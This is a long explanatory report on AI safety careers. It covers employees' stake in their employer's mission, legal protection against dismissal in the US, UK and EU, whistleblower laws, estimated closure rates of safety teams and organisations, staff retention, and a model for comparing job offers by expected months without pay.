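A psychological contract is an employee's unwritten understanding of what they and their employer owe each other. *Violations of Principle* (Jeffery Thompson and Stuart Bunderson, 2003) argues that a cause can be part of this contract, alongside pay and good treatment. Someone who accepts a lower salary to work on AI risk has in effect given up pay in exchange for the employer's promise to pursue that cause. If the employer then drops it, that person can feel cheated even though their salary and colleagues have not changed. They may also think it right to stay and fight, because the change harms the cause as well as them.

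Bunderson had earlier studied doctors employed by a large healthcare organisation. Doctors who thought it had failed as an administrator, for example in how it ran the workplace, were more likely to be dissatisfied and to leave. Believing that it had failed to respect their professional ideals was more strongly linked to lower commitment and worse performance.

The study covered doctors rather than AI researchers, and it measured their beliefs about their employer, so it can't show how often those beliefs were correct. But its findings fit the evidence on contract officials. An employer can't assume that changing a safety team's purpose did no harm just because most of the staff stayed.

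### Whether to stay

The main argument for staying is that someone inside can find a problem before a model is released and tell the people who can delay it. OpenAI's staff did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after a reorganisation that critics had expected to weaken safety. But this influence depends on whether managers listen, and OpenAI's managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests for computing power. A researcher deciding whether to stay should therefore give much more weight to decisions that changed because of the team's work than to how many meetings the team is invited to.

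Staying can also keep expertise in place until conditions improve. If the new Congress strengthens the US institute, it will need people who know how to test advanced models. Expertise can take a long time to rebuild, and Congress never reopened its Office of Technology Assessment. But this argument is weaker for someone who has stopped doing the work, because skills in this fast-moving field go out of date. The argument is strongest at an institute that still tests new models in private, as the American one does.

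A safety researcher who stays may lend credibility to an employer that no longer deserves it. The employer can mention the team to journalists, legislators and job applicants without saying what the team is no longer allowed to study. This matters more for well-known researchers than for junior staff, whose departure few outsiders would notice. Leaving quietly also does little to correct the false impression. Outsiders learned of the complaint about OpenAI's economic research, for example, because someone showed Cunningham's farewell message to WIRED.

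Staying also uses up time. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI to come within five years loses 40% of the period in which they hoped to help if they spend two years on work they consider pointless. Someone who expects progress to take decades has time to wait for a new director or a new government. In the meantime they may learn skills useful elsewhere, though a researcher who can't publish will find it harder to show those skills to another employer.

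A researcher who can't tell whether their job's purpose has changed can propose a project, or submit a paper, that their managers would clearly have accepted a year earlier, and ask for a decision by a certain date. If the managers approve it, the researcher may have been worrying too much. If they refuse because a method has failed or a detail is dangerous, the researcher can examine that reason and perhaps change their mind. If they keep postponing the decision, or object only that the result would look bad, the researcher should probably start applying for other jobs.

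## What legal protection do safety staff have against dismissal?

A safety researcher's legal protection against dismissal depends on the country, the contract and the length of service. Many AI safety posts are new or fixed-term, so the people in them often lack the protection usually associated with government or university work.

### American companies and nonprofits

Employment in the United States is normally "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time, without notice or a reason. An employer still can't dismiss someone for an illegal reason, such as race or pregnancy, or break a contract that promises more protection. But it can lawfully close a team to save money, or because its leaders have lost faith in the research, as MIRI's leaders did.

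The federal WARN Act rarely covers the closure of a single safety team. California's version covers more layoffs because it doesn't require that a minimum share of a site's jobs be cut, but it still applies only when at least 50 people are laid off. If a large company in San Francisco dismissed safety teams of 25 and 30 people in the same month, it would have to give all 55 people 60 days' notice, but it would not have to give notice if it dismissed only one of the teams.

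No general federal law requires severance pay either. Staff get it if their contract or the company's policy promises it, or if the employer offers it in exchange for a promise not to sue. The best time to ask for it is before accepting the job. Shares that an employee has not yet earned normally lapse on the last day, and at a successful AI company losing them can cost more than several months without a salary.

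### Probation and term posts in the US government

Most federal jobs begin with a probationary or trial period. In a vacancy notice for the US institute's Agent Security team, NIST warned that recruits may have to serve a one-year trial. The job then ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest", whereas in most jobs a manager has to act to dismiss someone at the end of probation.

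The trial could also last longer than the one year mentioned in the vacancy notice. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012) allows up to three years' probation for scientists and engineers, on the grounds that research results can be hard to judge after one, so a recruit should ask which period applies. The difference has mattered more since September 2, 2026, when OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* (2026) took effect and left dismissed probationers with only a limited appeal, which OPM itself decides.

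The advertised post is also temporary, although NIST can extend it for up to four years without a new competition. Kupor explains that when a term appointment ends on its agreed date, this is not a layoff and the agency owes no layoff notice. If the agency ends the appointment early because of a reorganisation, the layoff rules apply. The Department of Commerce's layoff handbook (2025), which predates the new federal rules, covers NIST's staff and people on term appointments.

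### Federal layoffs and appeals

In a federal layoff, a newcomer who has passed probation can score higher than a long-serving colleague. The agency adds up points for each person's last three performance ratings, with 7 for outstanding, 5 for the next level and 3 for the one below. If someone has only one rating, the agency triples its points. A researcher with a single outstanding rating therefore scores 21, while a colleague of twenty years with two outstanding ratings and one second-best scores 19. Veterans get up to five extra points.

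The score doesn't help staff if the agency abolishes their whole unit, because there is then no one to rank. But an agency can't freely redraw a unit's boundaries to take advantage of this, because changing them in the 90 days before it sends layoff notices requires OPM's approval and a genuine organisational reason. If the work moves to another agency, staff who spend at least half their time on it generally have the right to move with it before any related layoff.

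Appealing a layoff has become harder. The Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate agency, used to hear these appeals, but OPM now decides them. Government Executive (2026) describes the new rules as part of a move to centralise power over the federal workforce. According to OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals Frequently Asked Questions*, an employee has 30 days after the layoff takes effect to file. They must prove that the agency broke a rule and that they would otherwise have kept the job or had a materially better outcome. The agency has to hand over its record of the decision, but the employee can't demand further evidence, hearings are rare, and no court can review the result. A successful employee can get back pay and legal fees, but no damages.

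The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) bars anyone who took a substantial part in a decision from adjudicating the appeal against it. This is a real safeguard, but OPM still writes the layoff rules, approves some of the agencies' requests and judges the complaints.

Some senior officials have even less protection. On June 3, 2026, President Trump moved about 8,000 posts that influence policy into a category called Schedule Policy/Career. People in these posts can no longer appeal to the board against suspension, demotion or dismissal (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). The administration says it needs to remove poor performers faster, and its rule forbids loyalty tests and mass layoffs under the new category. Unions still expect political firings, and three lawsuits were pending in June.

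Under the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, people who lose a Schedule Policy/Career post for poor performance or misconduct get no severance. The category seems unlikely to include an engineer who tests models, but more likely to include an official who advises on what the tests mean for policy. The order applies to a list of specific posts, so applicants can ask whether theirs is on it.

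### Britain and the EU AI Office

As of December 2026, a British employer needs a fair reason to dismiss someone who has worked there for at least two years. The British government's *Unfair dismissal rights* explains that this period falls to six months for anyone whose job ends on or after January 1, 2027. The cap on compensation will be removed the same day. Faegre Drinker's *Unfair Dismissal Reform under the UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) gives that cap as the lower of 52 weeks' pay and £123,543.

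The change will be of limited help to the staff of a closed team, because redundancy is a fair reason for dismissal. An employer that really does close a team will usually win if it consulted the staff, chose fairly between them and looked for other posts they could fill. If it skipped these steps but would have dismissed the same people anyway, a tribunal may award only a few weeks' pay.

Statutory redundancy pay still requires two years' service, and it is small. Someone in their thirties gets one week's pay, capped at £751, for each full year of service. A researcher that age on £100,000 who is made redundant after three years would get £2,253. Civil servants may get more under their own scheme, depending on their contract.

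Fixed-term civil service posts in Britain have an advantage over American ones because British law treats letting a fixed-term contract expire as a dismissal, which an employee with enough service can challenge. After four years on successive fixed-term contracts, an employee normally becomes permanent unless the employer can justify another fixed-term contract.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models, hires many of its specialists as contract agents. The EU's staff rules limit these contracts to six years, including renewals. If the contract allows the Commission to end it early, the Commission must give at least a month's notice and pay a third of the basic salary for the time left. That makes early dismissal expensive, but someone whose contract runs out gets no such payment.

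### Universities

Tenure is the strongest protection in this field. A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for a serious cause, such as misconduct, or in exceptional circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closure of a department. The American Association of University Professors found that about 24% of US faculty held full-time tenured posts in autumn 2021, down from 39% in 1987. Postdoctoral researchers and research engineers, who do much of the work in an AI safety group, rarely count as faculty. The professor might be the only tenured member of a typical group. British universities have not been able to offer traditional tenure to new staff since the late 1980s.

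When an American university lets a grant-funded or fixed-term contract expire, this does not count as a dismissal. The university seldom has to give a reason, and the researcher has few grounds for appeal. British law does treat expiry as a dismissal, so researchers with two years' service had some legal rights when Oxford declined to renew the last contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute. A claim for redundancy pay would not have saved the institute, however.

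### A researcher with fourteen months' service

The table covers a hypothetical researcher in their thirties who started work in early October 2025 and whose employer announces on December 7, 2026 that it is closing their 30-person team. The researcher has passed probation, and the employer offers no other post.

| Employer | Notice | Payment for losing the job | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company in California | None required | None, unless the contract or company policy promises it | None, though the researcher can sue over an illegal motive |
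| US institute, on a term appointment | 60 days, or 30 with OPM's approval | None | To OPM, within 30 days of the job ending |
| UK AISI, on a fixed-term contract with a month's notice | One month | None | To an employment tribunal, because the job ends in January |
| EU AI Office, on a three-year contract that allows early termination | One month | Seven months' basic pay | A complaint within three months, then the EU's General Court |

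The EU AI Office pays a third of the salary for the 21 months left after the notice period. A permanent employee of the US institute would get only one week's pay in severance after fourteen months of service. If NIST's three-year probation applied, the researcher would not be included in the ranking.

In Britain, the result depends on the date the job ends. If the contract gave only the legal minimum notice, which is one week for this researcher, the job would end on December 14 and there would be no ordinary claim for unfair dismissal. A month's notice moves the end date to January 7, when six months' service is enough for a claim. The researcher would also need to act quickly, because most tribunal claims have had a three-month limit. Faegre Drinker expected that limit to double from October 2026, but three months is the safer deadline for anyone unsure whether the longer limit covers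 them.

A small American nonprofit would owe the researcher no more than the company does. A university might keep paying until the contract's end date, unless the contract makes the job depend on the grant.

### Protection for people who raise safety concerns

Whistleblower laws make it illegal to punish someone for making certain reports, even where employment is at will. They protect only reports on some subjects to some recipients, so a researcher needs to check both before speaking.

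California has the most specific law. Since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not to journalists. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

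The report must concern a breach of the state's AI transparency law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A researcher who thinks that a chatbot harms individual teenagers, or that managers are suppressing an unflattering paper, would probably need to rely on a different law.

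Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. It covers every industry, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees must reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. Much of what worries safety researchers is legal, so the law may not protect them if they report it.

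If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, a developer covered by the AI law must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A company that dismisses a whole team will find this easier to prove than one that dismisses a single critic. Legal protection for someone in the same position as the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 would depend heavily on what they had disclosed and to whom.

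Federal law has no equivalent general protection for warnings about AI, but it does protect employees who report securities violations. AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, notes that American staff may qualify. This protection became more relevant to Anthropic's employees when the company went public in November 2026, because a false statement to investors about safety testing could now be securities fraud. Employees who report a danger that the company has honestly disclosed would not be reporting securities fraud.

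In the European Union, the Whistleblowing Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an employee could safely report, for example, that a powerful model has inadequate cybersecurity. Contractors and suppliers can qualify for protection too. But the directive protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship, so a researcher in San Francisco with an American contract can report to the EU AI Office but isn't protected by the directive against dismissal. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that people who use the office's reporting channel should hear about any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

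US federal employees have broader rights on paper. The law protects them if they report a substantial danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken the law, and since 2012 it has also protected some reports about the censorship of research. A researcher at the US institute who believed that the halt to publications was hiding such a danger might be protected, but this would not entitle them to release classified results. Most federal staff can take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. Defense One (2026) reports that people in Schedule Policy/Career posts must instead go to the general counsel of the agency they are complaining about.

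### What the rules leave unprotected

A legal remedy can also come too late to be of much use. In early 2025 the government dismissed about 25,000 probationary employees, in the same campaign in which 73 people at NIST lost their jobs. A court found that OPM had acted wrongfully. According to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*, the government appealed, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction and that the workers were "simply out of luck". A researcher who needs an income can't wait for such a case to end before taking another job.

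Even when the rules work well, they mostly protect employees' salaries. When officials stopped the US institute from publishing its evaluations, they didn't have to rank staff, compensate them or give them 60 days' notice, because every post still existed. The guidance attached to Kupor's memo treats "shifts in the unit's goals or priorities" as too minor to need OPM's approval, even shortly before a layoff. British employees can resign and claim "constructive dismissal" if the employer seriously breaks their contract, but a contract that describes research duties broadly will usually allow a new remit.

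An American company can go further and make employees choose between the new work and losing their jobs. Tenure comes closest to protecting the work itself, because a university can't ordinarily dismiss a professor for studying an unpopular subject. But tenure doesn't oblige anyone to pay for the professor's computing power or research group.

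## How often do safety jobs end, and what do people do next?

Weak legal protection matters more the more often safety jobs end. One measure of this is the annual closure rate, the chance that an existing team or post will end within a year. For AI safety, estimates range from about 1% to almost 50%, depending on which teams and organisations they include.

### Three teams at OpenAI

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about 10 months. Its Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months, counting from September 25, 2024, the date Platformer gives for Altman's announcement of the team's leader. Preparedness lasted 33 months if OpenAI closed it at the end of July 2026. That makes three closures in a combined 59 months, or 0.61 closures per team per year.

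If the risk is constant, a rate of 0.61 closures per team per year means such a team has a 46% chance of closing within a year (1 − e^(−0.61)). The chance is below 61% because a team can close only once, so fewer teams are left to close as the year goes on. When the rate is small, the rate and the chance are almost the same.

If Preparedness still exists, as OpenAI maintains, there have been two closures in about 63 months, or 0.38 a year, and the chance falls to 32%.

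A bigger problem is that the rate is based on only three closures. The usual 95% confidence interval around 0.61 runs from 0.13 to 1.8, so the yearly chance of closure could be anywhere from 12% to 83%. The sample also leaves out AGI Readiness, because its start date is unclear. Adding it would raise the rate unless it lasted longer than about 20 months, the average for the other three.

### Why famous closures mislead

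Most people know of these teams because journalists reported that they had closed, which makes the estimated closure rate too high. Suppose that AI companies had 100 safety teams in mid-2023 and that 5% of the remaining teams closed each year. After three years about 14 would have closed, on average a year and a half after the start of the count. Someone who knew only about those 14 would calculate a closure rate of about 0.7 a year, roughly fourteen times the true rate.

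If 20% of the teams had closed each year, the same person would still get about 0.7. An estimate based only on closed teams therefore mostly reflects how long people have been watching, and we can learn very little from it about the true closure rate.

The remedy is to include teams that still exist, treating them as unfinished observations, which statisticians call "censored". Each surviving team adds its time to the total but no closure. In the example, the 86 survivors contribute 258 years and the 14 closed teams about 21. Dividing 14 closures by about 279 years gives the correct rate of 5% a year.

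A similar calculation is possible for real companies, counting from July 2023, when OpenAI announced Superalignment, to early December 2026. Google DeepMind's AGI safety group and Anthropic's interpretability team existed throughout and contribute 41 months each. The count must also include less famous closures. Within this period, Meta's Responsible AI team lasted about four months, Google's Responsible Innovation team about seven and AGI Readiness at most 15. With the three other OpenAI teams, there were six closures in 167 team-months, or 0.43 per team per year. If Preparedness still exists, the rate is 0.35.

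Even an annual closure rate of 0.35 is probably too high, since nobody publishes a list of the teams that carried on, which makes them easy to leave out of the count. A rate of 0.10 would require six closures in 60 combined years of team existence, and these eight teams supply only 14 of those years. Supplying the other 46 would require 13 or 14 more teams that survived the whole period. The large AI companies may well have that many between them, if every safety group with its own manager counts as a team. A reasonable guess is that a safety team at a large AI company has between a 10% and a 30% chance of closing in a given year.

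The result also depends on what counts as a closure. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes Google's 2026 decision to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Critics fear that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. But the team moved as a unit, so the move doesn't count as a closure here.

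### Whole organisations

Organisations close much less often than company teams do. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives founding years for 70 technical organisations and closing years for three of them (FHI, MIRI's research arm and an alignment group at New York University). By 2025 the 70 had existed for a combined total of about 280 years, which gives a closure rate of about 1% a year.

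That figure includes many years before the field grew, when none of these organisations closed. Since 2022 they have operated for a combined total of about 150 years, and three have closed, all in 2024. That is a closure rate of about 2% a year.

McAleese's list also omits some closures. AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, shut down in July 2023. Arkose, which encouraged experienced machine-learning professionals to work on safety, announced it was closing for lack of funding after asking all the major funders in its area. It had held calls with 311 professionals, 78% of whom said the first call had sped up their involvement. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, closed in 2025.

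Adding only these three would repeat the mistake of counting famous teams, so the calculation should also include the 45 non-technical organisations that McAleese lists separately. After removing duplicates, and counting MIRI as an organisation that changed its purpose, there are five closures in about 240 organisation-years since 2022, which is again about 2% a year.

| Sample | Closures | Time observed | Closures per year | Chance within a year |
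|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three OpenAI teams, if Preparedness closed | 3 | 59 months | 0.61 | 46% |
| Three OpenAI teams, if Preparedness still exists | 2 | 63 months | 0.38 | 32% |
| Eight company teams since July 2023, if Preparedness closed | 6 | 167 months | 0.43 | 35% |
| Eight company teams since July 2023, if Preparedness still exists | 5 | 171 months | 0.35 | 30% |
| 70 technical organisations since they were founded | 3 | 280 years | 0.011 | 1% |
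| Technical and non-technical organisations since 2022 | 5 | 240 years | 0.021 | 2% |

The true closure rate for organisations is probably above 2%. McAleese searched for organisations in 2025 and could easily have missed a small group that had failed two years earlier. Some directories also leave out closed organisations. For instance, Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* marks all 117 of its entries as active. If five more employers have closed unnoticed since 2022, the rate is about 4%.

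The best place to look for discontinued projects may be the AISafety.com map of the field, which has a "graveyard" for them, according to *Map of AI safety v2*. But calculating a closure rate requires each project's dates, and estimating how many jobs ended also requires knowing whether the project ever paid anyone. Many projects never do. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written after an attempt to map the whole field in spring 2026, describes many websites that people started enthusiastically and then abandoned.

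It can also be hard to say whether an organisation has ended. Ought transferred most of its staff to Elicit in 2023, but the nonprofit still exists. According to a comment on the same notes, Ought got about $8 million from selling its Elicit shares and now gives some of the money away. Ought would count as surviving in a list of organisations, even though most of its staff changed employers.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a timeline of 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, records only three closures: FHI, Superalignment and the FTX Future Fund. These are probably the first three that most people in the field would name. The focus on well-known closures makes company teams look more fragile than they are and hides the failure of small nonprofits such as AI Safety Support and Arkose. The timeline also records 11 changes of focus. Its compiler warns that such counts reflect what was easy to find,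 but a change of focus does seem to be a more common risk than closure.

### From a lost team to a lost job

None of these rates measures the chance of losing a job, because employees can be reassigned when their team closes. Mission Alignment counts as a full closure in the calculations, although OpenAI reassigned all seven people on the team. When a nonprofit like Arkose closes, its employees have no other job within the organization to move to.

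A safety team member's risk of losing their job depends at least as much on what the company does with the members of a closed team as on how often it closes teams. If company safety teams have a 25% chance of closing each year and the company dismisses 5% of a closed team's members, each member has a 1.25% chance a year of losing their job this way. That is lower than the 2% for people whose whole organisation might close. But Microsoft eventually dismissed about seven of the 30 people who had been on its ethics and society team. If that share were typical, the chance would be almost 6% a year.

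People also lose safety jobs when their team stays open. In October 2026, for example, ABC News reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers. Resignations are far more common than dismissals or job losses from team closures. By Kokotajlo's count, reported in Goldman, resignations nearly halved OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024.

### How long people stay

Fortune (2025) reported the best-known retention figures for AI companies, which come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm with its own data on workers. The figures measure the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. They cover all kinds of staff, so they are only a rough guide to safety teams.

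The other recent source is Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each company hired for every one who left.

| Company | Still there after two years (investor-made data from SignalFire) | Departures per year this implies | Hires per leaver (Zeki) |
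|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 |

Zeki's figure for Google DeepMind is from the third quarter of 2026, and the others are from 2025. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in spring 2023, so its position may have worsened a lot since the new hires in SignalFire's data joined.

For comparison, SignalFire (2026) estimates that about 9% of engineers at large technology companies leave each year. New hires tend to leave sooner than people who have stayed for years, so Anthropic's 11% looks ordinary, but OpenAI's 18% looks high.

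A company can have many hires per leaver because few people leave or because it is hiring fast. Zeki's growth figures help to distinguish the two. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year. If OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, it gained 4.7 people per leaver, so the number of leavers equalled about 21% of the staff at the start of the year (97 ÷ 4.7). The same calculation gives 7% for Anthropic. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. But they are consistent with SignalFire's finding that people leave OpenAI at a considerably higher rate than they leave Anthropic.

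There seem to be no comparable figures for safety nonprofits. Even rough numbers are rare, though FHI extended perhaps 30% of its short contracts. Government institutes are so new that a short average stay would mostly reflect how recently they hired people. Turnover among American directors is easier to see, with three leaving between February 2025 and July 2026.

### Where people went

The best-known people who left OpenAI's safety teams mostly stayed in the field. Leike, Schulman and Burns went to Anthropic, and Brundage moved into independent policy work. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a secretive company that by spring 2026 had raised about $3 billion and employed perhaps 50 people. Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that makes forecasts.

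The reasons people left are harder to establish. From at least 2019 until the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, those shares were often most of what they had earned. People who left quietly in those years may therefore still have had strong objections.

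Zeki's data on Google DeepMind is useful because it includes less well-known people. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three competitors, with 25% joining Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. The data doesn't separate safety researchers from people who build models, but the two groups share many skills.

Most of the larger organisations that had taken FTX money survived, including ARC, Lightcone, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, which received $6.6 million from the Future Fund in July 2022. AI Safety Support closed eight months after FTX failed. By July 2022 it had received $200,000 from the Future Fund, out of $425,000 in grants listed by the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. A commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* blamed the closure entirely on a lack of funding and warned that the organisation could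 not easily restart, because people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. The timing suggests that the loss of FTX as a possible donor contributed, though the Future Fund had supplied less than half of the listed money.

There is little record of what happened to the many people who had small FTX grants, or to the US institute's ordinary staff, including any who were among the 73 people NIST dismissed in March 2025.

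The outcomes were probably worse than these accounts show, because they would not include, for example, a junior researcher who gave up after six months of applications and took a job in banking.

### What economists have found about displaced workers

Economists call workers displaced when they lose a job because their employer closed or cut back. The classic study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, followed people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with the same employer. Five years after leaving firms that were shrinking sharply in the 1980s, these workers were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

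How much a layoff reduces later earnings depends heavily on the state of the economy. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men who lost jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with the same employer. Those laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years' worth of their previous earnings over the next two decades, compared with 2.8 years' worth for those laid off when it was above 8%.

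These numbers don't apply directly to AI safety. Both studies were limited to people who had been with an employer for years, while many safety staff have been in their jobs for only a year or two. The field has also grown throughout the period. Zeki found that hiring of researchers and engineers by AI companies has risen by 23% a year since 2022.

Economists disagree about what causes these losses, and the cause affects whether safety staff are likely to suffer similar ones. Johannes Schmieder, von Wachter and Jörg Heining found that displaced German workers lost wages largely because they moved to employers that paid everyone less. If that is the main cause, a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic should lose very little, but one who moves to a small nonprofit could lose a great deal, perhaps including shares worth more than their salary.

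Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Stephen Woodbury reached a different conclusion about workers in Washington State who lost jobs during the Great Recession. Moving to lower-paying employers explained only 17% of the fall in their wages. More than half came from losing a job that had suited the worker unusually well. If they are right, the people most at risk are those with rare skills that few employers want, such as MIRI's theorists. Engineers who test large models also have scarce skills, but several companies and governments are competing to hire them.

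Junior staff may also be at greater risk than the field's growth suggests. SignalFire found that hiring of new graduates at large technology companies in 2026 was about 65% below its 2019 level, even though research engineers had become a larger share of engineering staff. A recent graduate who loses a job could therefore find it much harder to get another than a senior researcher would.

The effect of recessions probably applies to safety jobs too, but the national unemployment rate is the wrong indicator. US unemployment was under 4% when FTX collapsed, yet it was a terrible month for a grantee to look for money because many others were applying to the same few funders. A fall in AI share prices could have the same effect across the whole field, even while the rest of the economy was doing well.

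Earnings also don't measure everything people lose when a safety job ends. If a nonprofit closes and one of its safety researchers doubles their salary by taking a job improving a company's chatbot, an economist would record a gain. The researcher may still see it as a loss, having accepted low pay to work on safety.

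## How should instability count when choosing between safety jobs?

For someone choosing between jobs, how long it would take to find other work matters as much as how likely each employer is to close. Someone who gets a new job within a month loses far less than someone who searches for a year. Estimating how many months without pay each offer is likely to lead to is therefore a better way to compare them than looking only at the risk of closure.

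### Expected months without pay

If the chance of losing a job is h every year, the chance of keeping it for T years is (1 − h)^T, so the chance of losing it within that time is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Multiplying the chance of losing it by the months of job search that severance pay wouldn't cover gives the expected unpaid time.

Suppose a researcher planning for the next three years has two job offers. The first is to test models at a young company, where the chance of losing the job is 30% a year. Many employers want testers, so finding another job would take four months, and the company pays three months' severance. The second is to work on theory at an established institute, where the chance of losing the job is 10% a year. Few organisations employ theorists, so finding another job would take eight months, and the institute pays one month's severance.

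| | Testing job | Theory job |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss within three years | 1 − 0.7³ = 66% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27% |
| Unpaid months after a loss | 4 − 3 = 1 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Expected unpaid months | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The testing job is more than twice as likely to end, but it leads to only about a third as much unpaid time.

These inputs are all invented, and both risks are well above what the measured closure rates suggest. With more realistic risks of 6% for the testing job and 2% for the theory job, the expected unpaid time falls to 0.2 and 0.4 months. The calculation also counts at most one job loss, so it ignores the chance that the next job ends too.

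It also treats the length of a search as certain, which makes severance look more useful than it is. If a tester's search is equally likely to take one month or seven, the average is still four, but three months' severance more than covers the short search and leaves four months of the long one unpaid. The average unpaid gap is then two months instead of one, which doubles the testing job's expected unpaid time to 1.3 months.

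Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change | Testing job, unpaid months | Theory job, unpaid months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| The testing job is certain to end | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| The testing job pays no severance | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| A tester's search takes eight months | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| A theorist's search takes three months | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The theory job's risk is 2% a year | 0.7 | 0.4 |

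No increase in the testing job's risk can reverse the result, because even if the job were certain to end, the applicant would go only one month without pay. Losing the severance or taking twice as long to find work would easily reverse it. An applicant will therefore often learn more by asking how long former employees took to find work than by trying to refine a guess about whether the team will close.

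Averages can hide an outcome that a particular person could not cope with. Someone with three months of savings could manage one month without pay but not seven, and might choose the testing job for that reason alone. Someone whose visa depends on their employer might choose the theory job, because any job loss could force them to leave the country.

The difference in unpaid time is also small compared with ordinary differences in salary. The theory job would make up for it over the three years by paying about 4% more.

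### What the formula leaves out

Severance replaces lost salary but not lost research time. Without subtracting the months it covers, the expected time out of work is 2.6 months for the testing job and 2.2 for the theory job. So a researcher who cares mainly about the work should slightly prefer the theory job, even though it is worse financially.

Losing a job can also waste work already done. The testing job has a 49% chance of lasting two years and the theory job has an 81% chance. If a two-year project is worthless unless someone finishes it, the tester's project would have to be about 1.7 times as valuable as the theorist's to have the same expected value. A project that produces a usable result every few months loses much less.

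A change of purpose can be included in the same way as a job loss. If the theory job also has a 15% chance each year of turning into work the researcher did not sign up for, the chance that both the post and its purpose last three years is (0.9 × 0.85)³, or 45%, compared with 73% for the post alone. A change of purpose should count for less than a dismissal, though, because the researcher can look for another job while still being paid.

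A job affects how long the next job search takes. Three years of published work with several collaborators will usually shorten it, while three years of confidential work on one company's internal tools may lengthen it.

### When the job and the fallback fail together

A fallback is useful only if it is still available when the first job ends. Suppose a nonprofit researcher has a 10% chance of losing their job this year, and the organisation they would turn to next has a 10% chance of being unable to hire. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance of both happening is 1%. But if one donor funds both organisations and has an 8% chance of withdrawing from both, the chance rises to about 8%, and the fallback would be unavailable in about four out of five cases where the researcher needed it.

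Neither organisation looks riskier when examined alone, so an applicant has to ask who funds both. Training programmes can depend on the same donors too. John Teichman of MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for their donations, and says MATS could not run its upcoming programmes without them. All three also fund nonprofits that might hire MATS graduates.

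A past employer can also rule out a fallback job. Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at the US institute because he had worked at Anthropic. In the same dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no organisation doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described this as beyond his department's authority. Such a ban would not stop a university with military contracts from hiring a former Anthropic employee, but it could end a joint project with Anthropic that funded the post.

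An employee of an AI company may hold most of their wealth in its shares and plan to move to a nonprofit if things go badly. If the nonprofit's donors also hold AI shares, a crash in AI share prices could reduce both the employee's savings and the nonprofit's hiring. A government institute would be a better fallback in a crash, but a worse one if the company were in a dispute with the government.

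### Ambition and stability

80,000 Hours generally favours ambitious career plans with a fallback. Its *Planning to adapt* says that a sufficiently ambitious path has a good chance of failing, and that this is fine as long as readers have worked out what to do next. It recommends a framework adapted from Reid Hoffman's book *The Start-up of You*, in which plan A is the best guess at a next step, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is a temporary fallback if everything goes wrong.

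The usual argument for taking risks is that money has diminishing returns but helping people does not. A second $100,000 improves a person's life less than the first, so it makes sense to be cautious with one's own income. By contrast, helping the thousandth person matters as much as helping the first, so a 10% chance of helping 1,000 people is worth more than a certainty of helping 50.

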